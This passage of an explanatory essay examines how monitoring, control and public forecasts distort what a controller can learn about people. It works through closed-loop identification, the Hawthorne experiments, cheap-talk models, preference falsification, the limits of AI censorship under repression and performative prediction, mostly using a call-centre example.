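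This would also explain why Kipnis's supervisors, who wrote the orders themselves, gave the workers so little credit. It fits Festa's results less well, because autocratic leaders also gave the orders themselves but rated their subordinates no lower than democratic leaders did. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation by varying how conspicuous the control is while keeping its effect on behaviour the same. People who choose to monitor others, unlike these trustors, may also start out more suspicious.

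The two errors lead to different mistakes. A supervisor who wrongly credits her monitoring for an operator's effort keeps monitoring someone who would have worked just as hard without it. If she wrongly credits the operator instead, she stops monitoring him and is surprised when his effort drops.

### The same problem in control engineering

Engineers face this problem when they try to work out how a machine behaves from data recorded while a controller was running it. They call the task closed-loop identification because the controller's actions both depend on the machine's output and affect it.

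The call centre can serve as the machine. Let y(t) be the number of points by which an operator's score for following the script is above or below target in week t, and let u(t) be the extra pressure that the supervisor applies. Next week's score is then

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise.

The number a is the share of a deviation that would last into the next week if she did nothing. The number b is the effect of one unit of pressure, and the noise is everything else that moves his score. Suppose she responds to each deviation in proportion, so that u(t) = −k·y(t). Engineers call k the gain. With k = 1, she applies 10 units of pressure when he is 10 points below target. Putting her rule into the equation gives

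y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + noise.

She can work out a − bk from her records, but not a and b separately. If k = 1 and 40% of a deviation in her records lasts into the next week, all three explanations in this table fit equally well.

| Explanation | a | b | Share lasting when k = 1 | Share lasting when k = 0.5 | What is left of a 10-point lapse after four weeks without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
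| Lapses persist, and pressure works well | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 6.6 points |
| Lapses fade, and pressure helps a little | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 points |
| Lapses fade quickly, and pressure does nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 points |

A supervisor will believe the first explanation if she credits her own control, and the last if she credits the operator. In the monitoring example, more days of data eventually separate the two kinds of operator, because they behave slightly differently even when monitored. Here the explanations predict exactly the same scores, so no amount of data from this arrangement can tell them apart. This failure of identifiability can also arise when a published prediction changes the behaviour it predicts.

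The supervisor won't notice anything wrong while she keeps k at 1, because each explanation predicts the behaviour she induces equally well, but she will notice when she goes on leave. If the first explanation is right, most of a lapse in her first week away will remain when she returns a month later, whereas if the last is right, almost none of it will.

She can resolve the ambiguity by trying a second gain. If she halves her response to k = 0.5 and finds that 65% of a deviation now lasts, she has two equations, a − b = 0.4 and a − 0.5b = 0.65. Solving them gives b = 0.5 and a = 0.9.

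The ambiguity also depends on her reacting at once and always by the same rule. If she reacts a week late, so that u(t) = −k·y(t−1), next week's score depends on this week's score through a and on last week's through bk. She can then separate the two effects in her records and, since she knows k, work out b. Real supervisors are often late, distracted or inconsistent, so their records may contain more information than the simple equation suggests. To use it, they need to record their own actions as well as the operator's.

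### Varying control on purpose

A controller can deliberately make some of her actions independent of the target's behaviour, without waiting for a holiday or an accident. The supervisor could add a random amount to her usual pressure each week. She could then learn how well pressure works by checking whether scores rise after weeks when the random amount was high, since neither the operator's behaviour nor her own judgement determined which weeks those were.

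Varying the pressure to estimate b makes the operator's control worse in the meantime. Suppose that the weekly noise in her score has a standard deviation of 5 points, that b is really 0.5, and that she varies her pressure by 5 units. After 50 weeks, her estimate of b has a standard error of 5 / (5 × √50), or about 0.14, which is just enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.2. During those weeks, the variation raises the average squared deviation from target by 25%. Varying her pressure by only 2 units raises it by just 4%, but she then needs about six years to estimate b equally precisely. The total increase in squared deviation is the same either way, because 25% for 50 weeks equals 4% for about 313 weeks.

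In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum formulated the general problem and called it dual control. Each action a controller takes both steers the system and affects what the controller can learn about it. The action that steers best now may reveal nothing new about the system, so the best strategy sometimes accepts a worse result now to get better ones later. Finding that strategy is hard because it has to account for every way the controller's estimates might change, as well as everything the system might do. Engineers can solve the problem exactly only in simple cases and otherwise rely on approximations.

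For the supervisor with the conscientious and less conscientious operators, dual control means deciding whether to stop monitoring an operator to see what he does. Suppose monitoring an operator for a day is as bad for her as losing 0.1 of a good day's work. If she monitors everyone, she gets 0.925 − 0.1 = 0.825 good days per operator per day. If she monitors nobody, she gets 0.6. Ideally, she would monitor only the less conscientious operators.

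To find out which kind each new operator is, she could leave him unmonitored for five days, which would lose her an average of 5 × (0.825 − 0.6), or 1.125, good days. She does best afterwards to leave him alone if he worked hard on at least four of the five days, and otherwise to monitor him. On average, this gains her about 0.015 good days per day compared with monitoring everyone, so she needs about 74 more working days to make up the loss. If operators usually leave sooner than that, a supervisor who cares only about output does better not to find out what they are like.

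The supervisor loses even this reason to learn if monitoring uses up the equivalent of 0.05 good days or less. Monitoring a conscientious operator then does at least as well (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90) as leaving him alone, so the supervisor can never gain overall from the trial. An agent rewarded for understanding operators would still want to run it.

Trustors can get a fair sample with less sacrifice by not announcing when they monitor. In two conditions of Schweitzer and colleagues' first study, trustees did not know which rounds were monitored, so they could not save their good behaviour for those rounds. They cooperated in 71% of all rounds when the chance of monitoring was 40%, and in 83% when it was 80%. Overall cooperation did not differ significantly from that under announced monitoring. *Trust but verify* (Ho, 2005) reports an earlier experiment with 210 participants, in which announcing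 the monitoring increased trusting behaviour in the monitored rounds but reduced it overall.

Unannounced monitoring shows only how people behave when someone might be watching. Across the announced and unannounced conditions, trustees cooperated more when monitoring was frequent than when it was rare, so the monitoring system partly shaped their behaviour even in rounds when nobody was watching. To learn how someone behaves without control, a controller has to stop exercising it for a while, and the target has to believe that she has stopped. An operator who suspects that his five days without monitoring are a trial, and that his freedom afterwards depends on them, has as much reason to work hard as if the controller were listening to every call.

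## How people change when watched and what they hide from the powerful

An operator who works harder because his freedom may depend on it is responding to his supervisor's power. People may also behave differently in front of someone who has no power over them and only wants to know what they do. When observing or measuring people changes them, researchers call the effect reactivity. It could mislead an agent that only wants to understand people as much as one that wants to control them. If so, it would make every observer's model worse without putting the controller at a particular disadvantage.

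### The Hawthorne experiments

The most famous example comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, which made telephone equipment. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in departments where women assembled relays and wound coils, to test whether better light raised output. According to the usual account, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention. This became known as the Hawthorne effect.

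For decades nobody properly analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most scholars thought the data no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the data in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The engineers had made all their lighting changes on Mondays, because the plant closed only on Sundays. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. Saturday output was always very low, so comparing a Monday with the previous working day would have shown an improvement whatever the engineers did.

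The longer-term pattern is also weak evidence. In the first year, output in all three departments rose to about 10% above its starting level, then fell when the experiments stopped for the summer. In the second year, the engineers experimented in only one department. Its output peaked around 20% above the starting level, but output also rose substantially in the other two, and it fell in all three the following summer. Production seems to have dipped every summer, with or without an experiment.

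After adjusting for the weather, holidays and long-term trends, Levitt and List found that output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them. The difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same department and month. The higher output could therefore reflect a slow response to being studied, or some other improvement in the department where the experiments continued. Output also responded more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled and announced, than to daylight. We would expect this if workers were reacting to the experimenters, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

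### How much being studied changes people

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies that set out to measure reactivity directly, all but one of them in the health sciences. Twelve reported a statistically significant effect of some kind. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio was 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. If 50% of people would do something when not being studied, this ratio implies that 54% would do it when they knew they were being studied. The randomised trials alone gave a ratio of 1.06, or 51.5% instead of 50%, and their interval included 1, which would mean no effect. The studies differed so much that McCambridge and colleagues think we can't be confident about the size of the effect, its causes or the conditions that produce it.

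Asking people about their behaviour can also change it. An operator whose supervisor asks whether he intends to follow the script may become more likely to follow it. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found that such questions changed behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, included only randomised trials about health and found a much smaller effect, 0.06 standard deviations across 43 trials with more than 100,000 participants. With an effect that small, a random person who answered the questions would score higher on the measured behaviour than a random person who didn't about 52% of the time.

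Even that estimate may be too high, because Miles and colleagues found signs that trials with positive results were more likely to be published. In the six preregistered trials, the effect was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the trials with the lowest risk of bias still showed an effect of 0.07, so we can't dismiss the effect altogether.

Measuring people with devices gives similarly modest results. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a set of expert recommendations from 2021, describes good evidence that people walk more when they wear a pedometer, particularly one whose step count they can read. *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, a 2025 study, found no evidence that people were more active when they knew an accelerometer was recording them, although the researchers had expected them to be.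 Pedometers may therefore change behavior mainly because wearers can see how far they have walked, and less because researchers can.

Trials can miss reactivity if it affects all their participants. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues ran a trial in 2015, described in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022), to test whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms persuaded more patients to have a flu vaccination. Vaccination rose both with and without the posters, while public health data showed a general fall. The trial itself may have caused the rise, but comparing its two groups could not have revealed this. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, a 2026 study, has a related weakness. Its participants' activity barely changed while researchers openly monitored them, but the study had no unmonitored group, so they could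 have been more active than usual throughout.

Levitt and List point out that people don't always react to being studied, and that their reaction depends on economic and psychological conditions. This makes reactivity different from quantum measurement, to which writers often compare it. An observer can also prevent the reaction by staying hidden, whereas the limits on quantum measurement apply however careful the observer is.

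On this evidence, mere observation usually changes behaviour too little to ruin an observer's model. In the trust games of Schweitzer and colleagues, however, cooperation differed much more between monitored and unmonitored rounds, with an odds ratio of about 14. The comparison is rough, because sharing money in a game is very different from having a vaccination. But people apparently change most when the observer can use what she sees against them. The trustors could stop passing money to partners who cheated them, while most health researchers have nothing to threaten their participants with.

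### How conflicting interests make answers vague

The supervisor could ask the operator instead of relying on what she sees. Whether she learns anything from his answer depends on what she will do with it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of this problem.

Suppose the supervisor has to decide how much time the operator gets for each call. The right amount, θ, depends on how complicated his callers' problems are, which only he knows. It is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The supervisor wants to allow exactly θ. The operator always wants slightly more, θ + b, where b, his bias, measures the conflict between them. If she allows an amount a, her loss is (a − θ)² and his is (a − θ − b)². He can tell her anything without penalty, and she can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

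He can't credibly tell her the exact value of θ. If she believed every figure he gave, he would report θ + b. She would expect this and subtract b, so he would add more. She can still believe rougher statements, though. If the only choices are "simple" and "complicated", an operator with fairly simple calls who says "complicated" gets far more time than he wants, so he has a reason to tell the truth.

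Suppose there are N possible messages, and each covers an interval of the scale. When the supervisor hears a message, her best choice is the midpoint of its interval. An operator whose θ lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be equally happy with either message, or else some operators close to the boundary would switch. That requires the time he wants to be halfway between the two midpoints:

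θₙ + b = ½ [ (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 ].

As Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, shows in a set of lecture slides, this simplifies to a rule linking each boundary to the two before it. Written in terms of the lengths of the intervals, the rule is

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length ℓ, then N intervals fill the scale when

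Nℓ + 4b(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since ℓ must be greater than zero, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

We can also calculate how wrong the supervisor will be. If θ falls in an interval of length L, which happens with probability L, her average squared error is L²/12. Adding up L³/12 over all the intervals gives her expected error:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

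The first term is the error she would have if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the extra error caused by their unequal lengths.

With a bias of 0.05, three messages are possible, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1, but four are not, since 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above 1. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The operator can credibly say his calls are simple, moderate or complicated, but the more time he asks for, the less precise his message is. The supervisor's expected error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she never asked.

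If the bias is 0.25 or more, not even two messages are possible. He says the same thing whatever his calls are like, so N is 1 and her error is 0.083, as if they had never spoken. Yet he knows the answer exactly, and they agree that harder calls need more time. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof that messages must take this form, but they confirmed the result.)

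These figures are the best the two can do. There is always another stable outcome, in which she ignores everything he says, so he has no reason to say anything meaningful. The same reasoning applies to what people value. If θ is how much the operator minds working weekends, and he wants fewer weekend shifts than she would give him if she knew θ, he can tell her only roughly how much he minds.

### Power without conflict, and conflict without power

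The bias, b, measures how far two people's wishes differ, not how much power one has over the other. If the supervisor and the operator agree on how long each call should take, b is zero and he can tell her θ exactly, even though she can dismiss him. He can also be frank with a stranger on a train who thinks call-centre workers have it too easy, because the stranger has no say over his calls. People have a reason to distort their answers only if the listener wants something different and can act on what they say. Control therefore degrades this kind of information only when the two people's interests conflict.

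This complicates the comparison between a controller and an agent rewarded only for prediction. If operators know which is which, they will be vague with the controller and frank with the predictor, and the controller will end up with the worse model. If they can't tell them apart, they will be equally guarded with both. Staff at a company that once used a survey to decide whom to dismiss may give vague answers for years, even to a researcher who means no harm.

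A credible promise can restore the information. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out the best rule a listener in this situation could commit to. Under this rule, the supervisor promises to allow the operator any amount of time he asks for, up to 1 − b. He then has no reason to mislead her, so he asks for what he wants, θ + b. If she knows b, she can subtract it to learn θ, unless he wants more than the limit, which happens when θ is above 1 − 2b.

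Under this rule, the expected squared difference between the time she allows and the time she would ideally allow is b² − 4b³/3. Her estimate of θ is much more accurate, with an expected squared error of 2b³/3.

| Bias b | Possible messages without a promise | Error in her estimate without a promise | Error in her estimate with a promise | Error in the time she allows with a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
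| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.0007 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

She learns more than she acts on because she has promised not to use all of it. Once she knows θ, she would rather allow θ than θ + b, and if the operator suspects that she will, he becomes vague again. So something has to hold her to her promise, such as the neutral arbitrator that Goltsman and colleagues imagine, whose decision binds her. When b is 0.5 or more, no promise helps, because the best limit is so low that she would allow the same time whatever he said.

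She could also let him decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a manager does better to hand a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask him for information, unless their conflict is large compared with her uncertainty. In the example, her loss is b² if he decides, which is smaller than her loss from asking him as long as b is below about 0.29. She also finds out θ from his choice, so she learns more by giving up control of the decision than by keeping it and asking him.

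Occasional misunderstandings can help too. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, studied what happens when messages sometimes get garbled. If the supervisor can't be sure that a request for little time is genuine, she allows somewhat more than requested. This is closer to what the operator wants, so he has less reason to exaggerate. With a bias of 0.1, garbling one message in 126 cuts her expected error only slightly, from 37/1200 to 36/1200. But when the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, garbling lets him tell her something when he could otherwise tell her nothing.

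How much the supervisor learns also depends on what she asks. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants a sale and doesn't care which one the customer buys. The customer would learn nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but she can believe the seller about which is better for her, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, every operator who wants more pay has a reason to say he needs it badly, so the supervisor learns little by asking. If she asks whether he would prefer a later start or a longer lunch, and both are equally easy for her to grant, he has every reason to be honest. She may therefore learn what her operators care about most, even if she can't learn how much they care about it.

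### Whether control signals distrust

The theory doesn't specify how often control signals conflict. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's 2006 article *The Hidden Costs of Control* is the best-known test of how people respond to control. One participant, the agent, decided how much to give another, the principal, at their own expense. The principal could first impose a minimum, which would make selfish agents give that amount instead of nothing. But many agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when she left the amount up to them.

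Someone who would have given 30 if trusted might give 12 when the minimum is 10. A principal who always imposes the minimum sees only the 12. She could conclude that people are ungenerous and that she was right to impose the minimum. The trustors in the trust games made the opposite mistake by trusting too much.

The effect seems to be smaller than the original experiment suggested. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs were mostly too small to undo the benefits of the minimum. A principal who cares only about how much she gets may therefore still do better by imposing one. But the minimum still hides who would have been generous, which matters if she wants to understand the agents.

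Setting a minimum limits what agents can do and also shows them that the principal doesn't trust them. Abraham and Krcal (2026) separated these two effects in *(De)Motivational Effects of Feeling (Dis)Trusted*, a University of Reading discussion paper, using an experiment with 452 participants. Each group had a manager and two employees. The employees earned a fixed wage and had 40 "work hours", which they could keep for a small payment or send to the manager. Each hour sent by one employee earned the manager five times as much as an hour sent by the other.

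In some groups, the manager saw both employees' answers to four personality questions, such as whether they liked to plan their travels, and then chose which employee would matter more to her earnings. In the other groups, the choice was random. The choice didn't affect the employees' wages or how much an hour was worth to them if they kept it, and the manager couldn't monitor, restrict or punish anyone.

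Employees whom the manager had made less important sent her an average of 9.42 hours, compared with 16.36 from those whom the random device had made less important. After adjusting for how much each employee had sent in an earlier task, the gap was about 5.4 hours. Employees whom the manager had made more important sent slightly more than those chosen at random (26.17 hours against 23.97), but the difference was not statistically reliable. Being passed over by the manager therefore reduced what employees sent by more than being chosen increased it, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from being chosen.

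The answers to the personality questions didn't predict how generous employees were, so the managers had no good reason to trust one employee more than the other. A manager who later saw how few hours the less trusted employee had sent might still think she had chosen well.

Abraham and Krcal explored why the less trusted employees sent less. Compared with employees in the random groups, these employees thought their managers expected about 6.7 fewer hours from them, and they reported feeling worse about the decision. Both could explain why they sent less, but the employees reported these beliefs and feelings after deciding how much to send, so they may have been justifying what they had already done.

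The experiment supports the idea that control can affect people through what it signals as well as what it prevents them from doing. It measured only effort, and nobody asked the employees to tell the manager anything, so it doesn't show that distrusted people conceal things. An employee who puts in less effort for a manager who distrusts him might also tell her less, but that needs a separate test.

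### Hiding opinions from rulers

The clearest cases of concealment come from politics, where people can be imprisoned for expressing the wrong opinion. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People who falsify their preferences may go beyond keeping quiet and praise a government they hate.

Kuran's central point is that whether people speak up depends on how many others already have. Suppose all ten operators in a call centre dislike the script. One will complain regardless of what the others do. Two will complain once two colleagues have, and the other seven each need a different number of colleagues to complain first, from three up to nine. The first operator complains, nobody joins him, and the supervisor concludes that the other nine are content.

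Suppose that one of the two operators who would complain only after two colleagues had done so has a bad week and becomes willing to complain after just one. He joins the first operator, which brings in the next, and soon all ten are complaining. Nine of the ten are as willing to speak as before, and no one's opinion of the script has changed. Before that week, the supervisor could not have learned from any record of complaints how close she was to a revolt. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

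Others were as unprepared as the rulers, because preference falsification misleads anyone who relies on what people say in public, including their neighbours and foreign journalists. As with the company's staff survey, a powerful agent can make information less reliable for agents who have no power.

Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, called the ruler's side of the problem the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler can punish disloyalty, the less he can tell whether people who claim to support him really do. Suppose half the population supports him and all his supporters praise him. If 20% of his opponents also praise him, 83% of the people who praise him are supporters. If fear raises the opponents' share to 98%, only 51% of the people who praise him are supporters, and he learns almost nothing from the praise. Wintrobe argued that dictators therefore try to buy loyalty as well as punish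 disloyalty.

### Training AI on what censored people write

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that the dilemma also limits the AI systems rulers might use to see through the pretence. An early abstract of his research called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023).

A censorship system learns from examples of posts that censors would and wouldn't allow. Suppose 2% of posts on a social network would criticise the government if people felt free to write what they thought. Ten million posts would then contain about 200,000 critical ones. If fear stops 95% of those, about 10,000 are left for the system to learn from. Collecting ten times as many posts would bring the number to 100,000, but they would still come from unusually brave or careless people, or from people who had disguised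 their meaning. The system would still not learn what most critics, who stay silent, would write.

Yang tested the argument on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company uses, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang's 2025 conference abstract, reports that AI becomes less accurate at censorship as repression increases, especially during political crises, and that more data doesn't easily solve the problem.

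This is some of the most relevant evidence for the hypothesis because it directly measures a controller's model, which gets worse as control increases. But the model predicts which posts are politically sensitive, not what the people writing them value. The result for crises could also arise because a crisis brings new subjects and words, which would make a system trained on older posts less accurate even if everyone spoke freely.

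Yang also found that data from freer countries make the censorship systems more accurate. This supports the explanation that repression had removed useful examples from the domestic data, although a more varied collection of posts might help for other reasons. Either way, the finding suggests that controllers could get around the problem by using such data. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), which Yang co-wrote, warns that information from democracies can help AI built for repression in this way, and that censored material can affect AI developed in democracies.

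Foreign data are an imperfect substitute. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that political discussion in China often differs in language and style from discussion on Western platforms, and that the coded expressions people use on Weibo or WeChat may not resemble anything on Twitter. Foreigners' posts therefore reveal least about the people who are hardest to read.

Protesters can also express dissent in ways that contain nothing for a filter to catch. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, discusses the November 2022 protests in China, in which people held up blank sheets of paper, and the sudden end of the government's zero-covid policy that followed. The article also describes a tradeoff for the operators of every such system: if it flags people on slight evidence, it flags many who are harmless and may turn them against the government, but if it requires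 strong evidence, it misses real opponents.

Repression makes it harder for a government to choose whom to watch. Suppose a system scores how critical each person's posts are, and critics average 6 while supporters average 2. A threshold of 4 separates most of them. If fear makes critics write almost as supporters do, so that their average falls to 2.5, no threshold separates the two groups well. The government must then either watch almost everyone or miss most of its critics. If it watches and punishes more people, those who have been frank so far have a new reason to write like everybody else.

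## Predictions that change the people they predict

A government that punishes its critics changes what people write. Forecasts can also change what people do, even without a threat. If a supervisor tells her operators that she expects nearly all of them to follow the script next month, some will follow it because they think everyone else will. Her forecast then partly causes the result it predicts, and she can't tell from her records what the operators would have done if she had kept it to herself.

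In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount two 1954 replies, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which affect nobody, from public ones. Suppose the outcome is a share between 0 and 1. If the public forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher. So if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast rises, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces.

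Machine learning largely ignored the problem until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it a general form and founded the field that studies it. The paper defines a prediction as performative if acting on it influences the predicted outcome.

### Learning and steering

Perdomo and colleagues start from a distribution map, D(θ). For every model θ that a forecaster might deploy, the map gives the data that people would produce in response. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data,

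PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The model appears twice because it both makes the predictions and affects the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it has itself produced.

Suppose that operators follow the script on 60% of calls when nobody announces a forecast. If the supervisor announces a forecast θ, they move halfway from their usual rate towards it, so the rate becomes q = 0.3 + 0.5θ. Each call counts as 1 if the operator follows the script and 0 if he doesn't, and her penalty is the squared difference between this outcome and her forecast. Her expected penalty is

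q(1 − θ)² + (1 − q)θ² = q − 2qθ + θ² = 0.3 − 0.1θ.

With these numbers, the penalty falls as the forecast rises, so the highest possible forecast gets the best score.

| Forecast | Rate it induces | Squared gap between forecast and rate | Uncertainty about each call | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

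The stable forecast is 0.6, because a supervisor who announces it then observes a rate of 60% and has no reason to change it. The optimal forecast is 1.0, even though announcing it produces a rate of 80% and the undisturbed rate is 60%. The stable forecast gets a worse score, although it matches both the undisturbed rate and the rate observed after it is announced.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain why this can happen. For yes-or-no outcomes, the expected penalty is (θ − q)² + q(1 − q), where θ is the forecast and q is the true rate. The first term is the forecaster's squared error about the rate. The second is the uncertainty about each call that would remain even if she knew the rate exactly, and it shrinks as the rate approaches 0 or 1. By announcing 100%, the supervisor accepts an error of 20 percentage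 points in return for operators who behave more uniformly.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk in a different way, into learning and steering. If φ is the model in use so far, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is how badly the new model predicts people as they are now, and a forecaster reduces it by learning. The bracket is the effect of the change in people, and she reduces it by steering them. If the supervisor has been announcing 60%, switching to 100% raises the first term from 0.24 to 0.40. The bracket is −0.20, so the total is 0.20, which is lower than her current 0.24. She would not have chosen 100% if she had only been fitting her forecast to her records.

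This supervisor wants only a low penalty, so she would push operators away from the script just as readily if they usually followed it on 40% of calls. Even an agent rewarded only for accurate prediction can therefore have a reason to steer people. Researchers who compare a controller with such an agent need to keep the agent's predictions private, or it may change people too.

### How the incentive depends on influence

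Tsoy and colleagues worked out the optimal forecast for different strengths of influence. In their formulas, people move a fraction α of the way from their usual rate to the forecast. The table applies these formulas to operators whose usual rate is 60%. Announcing 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.240 for every α.

| Influence α | Optimal forecast | Rate it induces | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
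| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

A forecaster with little influence gains almost nothing by distorting her forecast. When her influence is 0.5 or above, her optimal forecast is always 0% or 100%, depending on whether the usual rate is below or above 50%. Tsoy and colleagues also found that when people move towards forecasts, a forecaster who plans for two rounds distorts her first forecast more than one who plans for a single round, because the people she changes now will be easier to predict later.

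They give the example of a company that estimates how well its own drug works. If patients do better because they believe in the drug, the most accurate estimate under this scoring exaggerates the benefit of an effective drug. The exaggeration helps patients but may make it harder to find out which drug on the market is best.

The result is different when people react against a forecast. Suppose operators relax when they hear that most of their colleagues follow the script, so that a forecast of θ produces a rate of 0.8 − 0.5θ. A supervisor who ignores her influence and announces the usual 60% gets a rate of 50%. In Tsoy and colleagues' model, a supervisor who allows for her influence announces 52.5%, which produces a rate of about 54%. Her forecast is nearly right, and it changes the operators' behaviour less than the 60% forecast does. So an incentive to minimise performative risk doesn't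 always make a forecaster distort behaviour more than she would by ignoring her influence.

These results all come from a model with a single rate and a linear response. Tsoy and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold in more complicated settings when influence is weak, but they didn't test it on people.

### Why a stable forecast is never refuted by its own data

In the worked example, the stable forecast matches undisturbed behaviour only because announcing the usual rate changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a stable forecast can go wrong. To apply their example to the call centre, suppose that experienced operators follow the script on 60% of calls without a forecast, and that any forecast above 50% raises this rate by a quarter of the excess. The stable forecast is then 63.3%. The supervisor who announces it sees 63.3%, and she cannot tell from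 her records that her forecast caused 3.3 points of this. The optimal forecast is 70%, which raises the rate to 65%.

Perdomo and colleagues also describe a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 10% of a group of applicants would default at the ordinary rate and 20% at the high rate, and the bank charges the high rate if its forecast is above 15%. A bank that forecasts 10% charges the ordinary rate and sees 10% default. A bank that forecasts 20% charges the high rate and sees 20% default. Both forecasts are stable because each matches the default rate it produces, so either bank could cite years of accurate predictions. The second bank would mistake the extra risk created by its high rate for risk the applicants already had.

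By definition, a stable model fits the data collected while it is in use at least as well as any other model does. A forecaster who checks her stable model against new data therefore won't find one that fits better. But those data don't show how another model would perform if people were responding to that one instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

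A forecaster can reach such a model through the common and good practice of retraining on recent data when accuracy falls. Suppose the supervisor in the worked example first announces 90%, then in each later round announces the figure she last saw. She sees 75%, then 67.5%, and each round halves the distance to 60%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and β measures how much a change in the data shifts the slope of the loss. Each round shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was.

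Retraining may never settle if people respond too strongly to the forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a forecast that a route will be fastest, which becomes false when many drivers take it and cause congestion. If the next forecast sends them all to another road, that road fills up and the first one clears. The bank's response also breaks the proof's conditions, because the interest rate jumps when the forecast passes 15%. This jump makes two stable forecasts possible.

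A forecast can also pass every reasonable check and still be nearly useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes a hypothetical event whose probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. No fixed forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure very slightly above it is right on average. As the two figures get closer, the errors that any continuous test could detect shrink to zero. Yet her expected penalty is about 0.25, the worst any forecast can get here, while a forecast of 0% or 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.01.

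Perdomo concludes that matching the outcomes is not enough, and that a good predictor in such a setting has to steer the outcomes. That follows if a good predictor is one with a small penalty, but neither forecast helps someone who wants to understand people. In this example people do almost exactly what the forecaster says they will, so she can learn almost nothing from her success about what they would have done without her.

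### The waiter and the telephone call

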